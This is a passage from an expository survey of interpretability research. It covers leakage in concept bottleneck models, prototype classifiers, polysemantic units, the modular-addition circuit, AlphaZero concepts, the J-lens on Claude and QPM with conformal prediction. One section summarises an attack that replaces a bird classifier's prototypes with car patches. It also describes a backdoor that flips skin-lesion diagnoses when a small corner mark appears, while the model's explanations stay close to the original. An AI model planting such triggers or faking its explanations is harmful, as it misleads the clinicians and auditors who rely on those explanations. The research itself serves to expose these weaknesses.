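Joint training encourages leakage, since g can reduce the error on the answer by passing extra information to f. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when g was trained on the concepts alone (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*). They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to output the probabilities of "four" and "five". A second network then had to use these two probabilities to tell whether a digit was odd or even.

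The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network's confidence that a digit isn't a four depends on the digit's shape, which also helps predict whether the digit is odd or even.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another of their tests, three numbers x, y and z were each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model had to tell whether at least two were positive. It had a unit for "x is positive" and one for "y is positive", but none for z. The answer depends on z whenever x and y have different signs, so the two named concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models were more than 90% accurate, unless λ was large. They must have passed information about z through the units named after x and y.

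One proposed remedy, listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), is to add a spare unit without a label in the hope that it will pick up the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this, the spare unit didn't reliably track z, and the named units still carried information about z.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found the same problem with real X-rays (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). They trained versions of the knee model with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value.

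| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten. With one, it was much more accurate than the predictor given that concept's true value, so most of its accuracy must have come from something else. The independently trained model was about as accurate as one would expect from a single concept.

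### Measuring leakage

To put a number on leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a unit's output reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. If c is the true concept, ĉ the unit's output and y the answer, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the entropy of y, the amount of information needed to identify the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. In the four-species example, identifying the species takes 2 bits. Knowing whether the wings are red gives 1 bit, and the unit's exact output gives both bits, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second score measures how much more information the units give about one another than the true concepts give about one another.

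Measuring concept accuracy doesn't reveal the leak. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced all the concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The only difference in training was λ, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

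Across eight sets of experiments, including ones on birds and skin lesions, the CTL score had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with this kind of shortfall after correction, so it is a useful warning but far from perfect. Parisini and colleagues also treat poor performance after corrections as a sure sign of leakage, which seems too strong. A unit that always outputs 0.6 for red wings and 0.4 for other wings contains exactly as much information as the true label, but a classifier that has only received 0.4 and 0.6 could still go wrong when a user enters 1.

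### Whether better training removes the problem

Leakage could be seen as just a defect of training. If f gets too much information from a probability, designers can give it a plain yes or no instead. Parisini and colleagues call a model *hard* if it uses yes-or-no values and its f is trained independently on the true concepts. In their experiments, hard models had leakage scores close to zero. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy was still high with probabilities but fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

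This reply is right for the kind of leakage in the "red wing" example. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Koh and colleagues' bird models give some idea of the loss, although their independent version is not fully hard, because f learns from yes-or-no values but receives predicted ones when the model is in use.

| Bird model | Wrong species |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% |
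| Joint training, f reads unrestricted scores | 19.9% |
| Joint training, f reads probabilities | 22.4% |
| Independent training | 24.0% |

On the X-rays, independent training had an error of 0.435, close to the 0.418 for joint training and the 0.441 for the ordinary network. This makes sense because radiologists use those same ten signs to assess the grade, so the model had little to gain from other information. A model without leakage can't use important information that its concepts leave out. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover.

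A less drastic remedy is to keep the probabilities and increase λ. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Once λ reached about 10, training often failed at the main task, or leakage rose again.

Even with hard (yes-or-no) concepts, a model may not use what their names mean. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept". With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time using yes-or-no values and 92% of the time using probabilities. The yes-or-no values leak nothing by Parisini and colleagues' definition, since they contain no more information than the true labels, but together they narrow down which digit an image shows. A list of 112 attributes could identify a bird in the same way, so high accuracy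 is weak evidence that the individual attributes matter for the reasons their names suggest.

A hard unit may also base its output on the wrong part of the picture. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their noisy bird annotations by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. A unit can then predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow's beak. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture affects an output, and found that the "wing pattern" concept depended on the entire bird under both independent and joint training. They caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. Still, the annotations probably affect which areas a model uses. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that models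 whose concept labels were the same for a whole class of chest X-rays used nearly the same areas for every concept, while other models in the study used clearly different areas for different concepts.

Some designers instead allow the extra information by adding a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers z that f reads along with the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting f to the concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. The designers hope that leakage will be harmless if the side channel holds everything the concepts miss and each named concept stays in its own unit.

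Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that this isn't enough. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average error after the correction, with z unchanged, and R_∅ is the average error before it. They show that the harm can be as large as you like even if the named concept stays in its own unit and the side channel is missing almost nothing. The reason is that f learned to read the predicted concept and z together. Correcting one without the other can change how f combines them, so the error moves elsewhere instead of disappearing.

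Users are also unlikely to check every concept, and a partial correction can do harm when a complete one wouldn't. Suppose f adds up two concepts whose true values are 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, which gives the correct total of 1. If a user fixes only the first concept, the total rises to 1.4 and stays there until she fixes the second. Verghese and colleagues found that training f to do well when all the concepts are correct doesn't reliably prevent this, so they add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. According to their summary, combining this training with the penalty makes such increases much rarer and smaller without hurting accuracy.

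That would make a radiologist's corrections more useful, but it wouldn't tell her what is in z, so the named concepts would still be an incomplete explanation. A hard model comes closer to a complete explanation, but it can use only the concepts its designers named.

### Prototypes that look like explanations

Another way to make a network readable is to show pictures instead of names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a new image with stored *prototypes*. Each prototype is a vector that training moves onto the nearest patch of a training image, so that people can see a picture of it. The network scores each class with a weighted sum of the similarities between the new image's patches and the prototypes. Chen and colleagues say the patches closest to a prototype generally share one concept. For one prototype, the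 closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses.

ProtoPNet measures similarity between its own internal vectors, not between the pictures that people see. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially designed noise, or the faint artefacts of JPEG compression, could distort these comparisons. Two patches can therefore look alike to a person but have vectors that are far apart, or the reverse.

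*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether visual explanations help people. Nearly 1,000 participants evaluated four methods, including ProtoPNet and another prototype model, ProtoTree. They rated how similar the matched parts looked, said whether they agreed with a prediction, and tried to tell predictions apart by their explanations. The explanations made people trust the models even when the predictions were wrong, and weren't distinctive enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

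*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ a lot. The study also hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. This is a fair objection to using the study to test how well people could follow the full calculation. It weakens the finding about trust less, because a picture that seems to match can persuade people with or without a similarity value.

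In *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), the prototypes of a bird classifier are pictures of cars. Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, a newer prototype model, to recognise the same 200 species that Koh and colleagues used. For each prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the patch with the most similar internal vector, and replaced the prototype with that vector. They then trained the model further to recover its accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species outside the dataset. The table shows the share of birds that three versions of the model classified correctly.

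| Version of ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one case, the most important evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Blue birds matched blue parts of cars, and red birds matched red parts.

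The experiment shows that a network can classify well with prototypes that seem irrelevant, so high accuracy doesn't confirm what a viewer thinks a prototype means. The headlight could be a reasonable picture of "small, round and shiny", and a blue door of "blue", since both are ordinary concepts that birds and cars share. If so, the original picture of a bunting's wing may also have stood only for "blue", although most viewers would have taken it to mean the wing. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are misleading, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the cars deliberately.

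PIP-Net, another prototype model, blocks this attack because it never moves its prototypes onto training patches, so there is nothing to swap. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked it by training it to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the picture, while keeping its explanation close to the original. In the most successful version, the mark changed 91% of the diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked pictures fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%.

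Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters, partly because any shortcut that such a model takes would at least have a name. Labelled concepts are also harder to swap for unrelated images, such as pictures of cars. But with leakage, a unit may encode something other than what its label describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in a unit labelled "young", so an auditor who read the label would look for a bias about age.

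## One concept without a name, or several concepts in one unit

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose which concept each unit is meant to track. When training alone determines what the units track, a unit that no label fits may be responding to several unrelated things or to one unnamed concept. In either case, the examples that activate it most strongly can look unrelated.

### Telling the two apart

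Suppose the inputs that activate a unit fall into two groups that look unrelated. Tracing how the network processes each group can help show whether the unit represents one concept or two. If a cat detector and a car detector feed into the unit separately, and later layers combine the unit's output with different units for cats than for cars, the network is probably using it for two concepts. If the same computation activates the unit for both groups, a single concept is more likely.

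A researcher can also compare effects on the output. If F is the list of output scores and u the unit's activation, the effect of a small change δ on input x is

Δ(x) = F(x, u + δ) − F(x, u)

If Δ is much the same for A and B, the network is using the unit in one way. For the unit for black and brown plumage, Δ would differ between the two. But this comparison is uninformative for a unit that feeds directly into the output scores, because such a unit changes the scores in the same pattern whatever activated it. For example, a neuron that raises the scores for both "cat" and "car" does so for every input that activates it.

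The last test is whether someone who learns the concept from examples of A alone can then recognise B. If A and B are two parts of one unfamiliar category, learning about one part should help with the other, whereas pictures of cats won't help anyone recognise cars. Experimenters more often teach with examples from the whole range and test with new ones. That is a weaker test of unity, because a learner can pass it by learning two concepts separately.

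None of these tests requires a name, but all of them give answers in degrees.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood case is a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the networks behind language models, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add whole numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, as a clock does with 12.

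A smaller, invented example shows what they found. With a modulus of 11 the numbers run from 0 to 10, and 5 + 9 gives 3. Suppose that one unit has these activations:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.00 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | −0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.65 |
| Steps of three from 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

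The unit is strongly active on 0, 3 and 8, and weakly active on 5 and 6. Someone using everyday words would label it "zero", "three" and "eight", and count three meanings. But one line of trigonometry gives all eleven activations for a number a:

activation = cos(2π · 4a / 11)

The 4 is the frequency, the number of complete waves between 0 and 11. The unit can also be described in plain words. Counting in threes from 0, with 0 following 10, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. If you arrange the numbers around a circle in that order, the unit is most active at 0 and less active the further you go round in either direction. So the unit has no everyday name, but a person could learn to predict its activity in a few minutes.

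Having a short formula for a unit's activations is weak evidence that the unit represents one concept, since "cat or car" is also a one-line rule. A constant plus five waves of different frequencies can reproduce *any* eleven activations exactly. The single-wave formula is more impressive because it gets eleven activations right with only a height, a frequency and a starting point, but what the network does with the wave is better evidence.

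Write w for 2π · 4/11. To add 5 and 9, the network starts with the cosine and sine of each number:

cos 5w = 0.42, sin 5w = −0.91, cos 9w = −0.14, sin 9w = 0.99

It then combines them using a standard identity:

cos(5w + 9w) = cos 5w · cos 9w − sin 5w · sin 9w = (0.42)(−0.14) − (−0.91)(0.99) = 0.84

This equals cos 3w, because 14 and 3 are at the same place on the circle. The sine of the sum works similarly. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(5 + 9 − c)), which is 1 for the right answer, 3, and 0.84 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 6. Because this gap is small, the network adds the scores from several frequencies. If we add frequency 1, the right answer scores 2, while 0 and 6 score only 0.70.

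Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies. It was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly 100% of the others right, which it couldn't have done by memorising answers. The researchers tried to approximate the activation of each of its 512 neurons with a simple combination of sines and cosines of the two inputs, all at a single frequency. For 433 neurons, this explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas increased the network's loss (the error that training minimises) by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy.

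The effects on the output fit the same account. For example, the 44 neurons that followed frequency 14 affected the output scores almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. Because these neurons feed more or less directly into the output, each was bound to have some fixed pattern of effects. The evidence is that the wave a neuron produces matches the wave it responds to. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage, while removing any other frequency did none.

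Most of these neurons respond to numbers that look unrelated to a person but are related in the network's processing. No single frequency explained the other 79 neurons as well, and some of them may really be mixtures. Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a lot of manual effort on a small network and a simple task. It also helped that mathematicians had already worked out trigonometry. A unit that followed an equally simple rule from a branch of mathematics nobody has developed would look polysemantic.

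### Concepts taught to chess grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have in AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. They published the work in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their units were directions in the network's activation space. They compared the activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along lines that it rejected, z⁻, and looked for the simplest direction v that separated them:

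minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every pair

This finds many directions, most of them uninteresting. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed a direction. They kept the direction only if the training improved the weaker version's choices in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and discarded directions that the human games captured just as well.

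Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and tried new puzzles. They learned from examples, without a definition. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

The AlphaZero study is the best evidence that a network can use patterns that are new even to experts and that people can learn. But it had only four players, too few to show how much of their gain came from learning specific concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. It is also weaker evidence that each direction represents a single concept than that the concepts are new. The lessons and the tests drew on the same range of positions, so if a direction had mixed two unrelated chess ideas, both the weaker network and the grandmasters could have improved by learning each idea separately. A stricter study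 would teach with only one visible type of position and test on another.

### New words

If people can learn such concepts, they could also name them, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). In their view, people and models divide up the world differently, so existing words often fit a model's concepts badly. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. People could also use new words to tell a model more precisely what they want.

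One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In the experiments, one new word controls the length of an answer and another makes answers more varied. Both work as instructions. Because length and variety are ordinary human concepts, the experiments show that the method can teach a model a word, but they don't show that the model has concepts that people lack.

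A follow-up by Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), comes closer. The researchers trained new words for things such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers, and asked the model what each word meant. They tested explanations by putting them into prompts in place of the new words and checking for the same behaviour. Sometimes a word that a person would consider unrelated produced the behaviour, and the researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. For example, asking for a "lack" answer produced shorter answers.

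It's unclear how much the "lack" example shows. A short answer lacks detail, so a person could see the connection in hindsight, and the seemingly private meaning may be a loose use of an ordinary one. A new word that works also doesn't show that the model already had the concept. Training can probably find an embedding for any behaviour that a set of examples shares and the model can produce, even one with two unrelated parts.

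### The case that networks learn human concepts

There is a good argument that unnamed concepts should be rare. If you know that something is a tree, you can predict that it has roots, what it will look like next spring, and what will happen if you cut it down. The category is useful for so many predictions that any learner with limited memory and a lot to predict should end up with something like it. People are such learners, and they have spent thousands of years naming the useful categories they found. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners converge on the same categories. If he's right, a unit that nobody can describe is more likely to be a mixture of concepts, or a by-product of training, than a single concept that people don't have.

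AlphaZero also provides evidence for this side. Nanda and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2021), who found that AlphaZero, without studying human games, learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and then reinvented human opening theory. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught were those left after a deliberate search for exceptions.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Using captioned pictures, they found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image network and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The two sets overlapped more when the language model was better. The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and the authors leave open whether that is a lot.

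Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of texts, which would hardly be possible unless the two spaces had something in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

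These tests compare networks with one another. Most of the networks learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people chose to take, so some of the overlap with human categories comes from the data. Even features that networks share may not match human concepts. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, which generates images, also learned to do modular addition with periodic features and trigonometric identities, a method people hardly ever use to add.

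The agreement has limits even there. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the problem with other algorithms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends Nanda and colleagues' analysis to similar mathematical tasks, found that the networks' solutions came from one family, but the particular solutions varied between networks.

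A defender of natural abstractions could reply that people invented trigonometry, so the adding network's concepts are human after all. This seems right, but it changes the claim from saying that people already have words for a network's concepts to saying that people could work out short descriptions of them. Under the revised claim, when a person or a language model fails to label a unit, that is only weak evidence that the unit is a mixture of concepts, because the short description may be hard to find.

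### What a language model can put into words

With a language model, researchers can also ask which of its internal states are ready to come out as words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for the Claude models made by Anthropic, where they work. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activations h_ℓ in layer ℓ affects the activations h_final in the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over positions and over 1,000 passages:

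J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Multiplying J_ℓh_ℓ by the model's unembedding gives a score for every token, so a researcher can list the words that these activations incline the model to say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally able to say, not just what it says in one passage. The method also gives each token its own direction in the layer. The researchers use the term J-space for everything that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

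The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested what the rest contributes. They made vectors for many concepts by recording the activations after a request such as "Tell me about France" and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance was in the J-space. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change which item it would name. Swapping the J-space parts of two items' vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

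The vectors in this experiment stood for things that have names, and most of each vector was still outside the J-space, so the other 93% shouldn't be read as concepts without names. Another experiment shows how a model can use something nameable without being about to name it. The model continued a passage with lines of even width and broke its lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and changing the directions for numbers in the forties to those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lists. The model answered 46, and the same change made it answer 65.

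"Number of characters in the line" is a description anyone could give. People can therefore have words for something that a model cannot readily report, and a method that reads only the J-space will miss some things people can name. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most SAE directions also lie largely outside the J-space, and many of those track grammar and other bookkeeping.

The same study includes a case in which many words stand for one concept. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked after each word which list words appeared in the top 25 of the J-lens. With unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were in the top 25 at any time. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the shared category through the directions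 of its members. Counting the words would have given dozens of meanings where the model apparently had one, "animal". If the category had no name, the list would have looked much the same, but nobody would have known how to summarize it.

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it shows names that span several tokens only in pieces. "Photosynthesis", for example, appears only as "phot". The researchers extended the method to about 12,700 whole words, and then to short phrases written by a second model. But they acknowledge that an abstract concept may be spread thinly over many tokens and hard to read, even if the model represents it as a single direction. The lists also don't show how the concepts in them relate to one another.

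Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, finds a similar gap in a language model built to be readable: its units detect more than can be named. The units combine inputs that each lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and training pushes these inputs towards one end or the other. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, 78% of the inputs became selective detectors with clear on and off states, but only about half of the units' inputs had effects that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The concepts that didn't decode tended to be abstract and spread over many units, and some became readable as words only in the last layers.

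A unit that is clearly on or off may still lack a single meaning. Oskin points out that superposition can make such a unit fire on an incoherent set of tokens. Conversely, a concept spread over many units may be coherent even though none of those units can be labelled with it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found J-lens lists they couldn't interpret. They don't know whether these come from noise in the method, concepts without single-token names, or content they failed to recognise. Studying the words for longer may not settle the question. A researcher could instead take two passages that produce the same unreadable list, change the activations behind the list in the same way in each passage, and compare the effects on the model's predictions. Similar effects would suggest that the list reflects one concept, even if nobody can name it yet.

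## Measuring polysemanticity by the predictions that improve when a unit is split

A unit that mixes several concepts should cause errors that a researcher can measure without naming the concepts. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure of polysemanticity on this idea, by splitting a unit into narrower ones and checking whether the network then predicts better. In one of its examples, a unit for black and brown would count as polysemantic if the network predicted better with a separate unit for each colour. Splitting a unit that tracks one unnamed concept shouldn't improve predictions, so the test could in principle tell such a unit from a mixture.

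The test needs a network in which one can trace exactly what each unit adds to each answer. In most networks, a unit's effect depends on thousands of other units, so Norrenbrock and colleagues use a classifier with an unusually simple last layer.

### A classifier that adds up five units

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, introduced this classifier, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model. They usually start from ResNet-50, an ordinary image network with 2,048 units just before its last layer, which scores every class with a weighted sum of all of them. A QPM keeps only 50 of these units and gives each class five. The *logit* of class y, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is

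z_y = Σ_{d in S_y} f_d

where f_d is the activation of unit d, averaged over the picture, and S_y is the set of five units that belong to the class. Every weight is therefore 0 or 1. CUB-2011, the usual dataset of 200 bird species, needs 1,000 assignments of a unit to a class, so each unit serves 20 species on average. (Both papers call the units "features".)

Training has three stages. The researchers first train the ordinary network, with a penalty that encourages its units to respond to different parts of the picture. A solver then chooses the 50 units and their classes by maximising

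Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_d′ r_dd′ s_d s_d′ + Σ_d b_d s_d

Here s_d is 1 if the QPM keeps unit d, and w_cd is 1 if class c uses it. The number a_cd is the correlation between the unit's activation and the class, so the first sum rewards giving each class the units that predict it. The second sum penalises keeping two very similar units, and the third favours units that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five units. In the last stage, the researchers fix these assignments and train the network further, so that each unit adapts to the classes that share it.

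Despite its simplicity, the QPM is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network. With ResNet-50, it classifies 85.1% of the birds correctly, against 86.6% for the ordinary network, and 74.2% of ImageNet pictures, against 76.1%. In one trained QPM, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird share four units. The bronzed cowbird's fifth unit responds to its red eye, which people also use to tell the two species apart.

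According to the *MonoQPM* paper, this design rules out superposition in the last layer. A layer that can only add up a few whole units can't read concepts from overlapping directions. The earlier *QPM* paper said more cautiously that the design "likely prohibits superposition". Neither claim covers the earlier layers, which are ordinary. But if the claim holds for the last layer, researchers can study polysemantic units there without having to account for superposition.

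### Why a shared unit collects several meanings

Training pushes the logit of the right class above all the others, so a unit that serves 20 species should be active whenever any of them is in the picture. It could recognise each species separately, but it is easier to detect a few simpler things that the species share. Norrenbrock and colleagues write the result as

f_d ∝ max_{c in C_d} P(c | x)

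where x is the picture and C_d is the set of concepts to which unit d responds. Each class that uses the unit must have at least one of these concepts. The maximum makes the unit work like the word "or", since one concept is enough to activate it fully.

Ideally, C_d would contain one concept that all the unit's classes share. Finding such a concept gets harder as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 units, each unit is used for 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't find one concept that matters equally to 100 classes. If the network did find one, it would probably be unnamed.

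Mixing concepts also does little harm during training. Suppose that one unit serves both gulls and sedans. When the picture shows a gull, the unit raises the logits of the sedans too. If Y_d is the set of classes that use the unit, and Y_c is the subset that has the concept actually in the picture, the false evidence for class y is

Δz_y = f_d · (1[y in Y_d] − 1[y in Y_c])

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The gull's logit gets f_d legitimately, and so Δz is 0 for the gull. For a sedan, Δz is f_d. But the sedan's other four units will mostly be inactive, so its logit stays well below the gull's and the mistake barely affects the training loss. The same amount of false evidence for a tern, which shares more units with the gull, could change the network's answer. Training therefore has a strong reason to keep similar classes apart and only a weak one to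 stop a unit from serving both birds and cars.

The *QPM* paper had already suggested, based on the red-eye unit, that units might be locally monosemantic but globally polysemantic. When Norrenbrock and colleagues looked only at the two cowbirds, a red eye raised the unit's activation by almost four times its average value. As they included species that shared fewer units with the bronzed cowbird, the link with red eyes weakened, because the unit responded to other things in those species. They describe this single case as anecdotal.

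### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Accuracy detects the false evidence poorly because that evidence goes mostly to unlikely classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of classes instead of one answer and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen average rate.

The method needs a score s(x, y) that measures how badly class y fits picture x. The researchers calculate the score of the *true* class for each calibration picture, none of which they used in training. They then find a threshold such that a large enough share of these scores are at or below it. For a new picture, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

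With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but a bad classifier needs larger sets to meet it than a good one does, so researchers compare classifiers by the size of their sets.

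The guarantee holds on average, so a method could include the true class for all of the easiest 80% of pictures and only half of the rest, and still reach 90% overall. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, note that nobody can guarantee the rate for each picture without strong assumptions about the data. They designed a score that comes closer to doing so in practice.

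Norrenbrock and colleagues use that score and a simpler one. Both start from the probabilities that the classifier assigns:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The simpler score, THR (for "threshold"), is the probability with a minus sign:

s_THR(x, y) = −p_y

A THR set therefore contains every class whose probability is above some cutoff. Romano and colleagues object that this applies the same cutoff to easy pictures, where one class has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where many classes have a little. Their own method, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up the probabilities of all classes that are at least as likely as y:

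s_APS(x, y) = Σ_{i: p_i ≥ p_y} p_i

An APS set starts with the most likely class and keeps adding the next one as long as their total probability stays within a threshold. If the probabilities were exactly right, a threshold near 0.9 would give 90% coverage. They usually aren't, so the threshold comes from the calibration pictures. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sets that hold 93% of the estimated probability but contain the true class only 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.93 would then give 90% coverage.

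APS is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities of unlikely classes. An image classifier may spread a few per cent of its probability over hundreds of classes, in an order that is mostly noise. If the true class sometimes falls deep in this tail, the threshold has to be very high, so the sets for other images also include much of the tail. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that one classifier needed APS sets of 19 ImageNet classes on average for 90% coverage. When they added a penalty for classes far down the list, the average fell to two. This sensitivity is a defect for most users, but Norrenbrock and colleagues use it because polysemantic units should put their false evidence in that tail.

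### A gull, a tern and two cars

In an invented example, all four of a classifier's classes use the same unit. On a picture of a gull, the unit has an activation of 3, which is the only evidence for the sedan and coupe classes. Splitting the unit into a bird concept and a car concept removes that evidence.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | APS score before | Logit after | Probability after | APS score after |
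|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 6 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 6 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Tern | 4.5 | 0.169 | 0.925 | 4.5 | 0.182 | 0.996 |
| Sedan | 3 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Coupe | 3 | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

(The sedan and the coupe are tied, and a random choice put the sedan first.)

Suppose that the calibrated threshold for APS was 0.97 before the split, which gave a prediction set of gull, tern and sedan. The researchers recalibrate the threshold after the split, because the split also changes the scores of true classes in the calibration pictures. If a picture like this one really showed a tern, for example, the score of the true class would rise from 0.925 to 0.996. With the old threshold, the new set would contain only the gull and miss the tern. If recalibration raises the threshold to 0.997, the new set is gull and tern, and the split has removed one wrong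 class, sedan.

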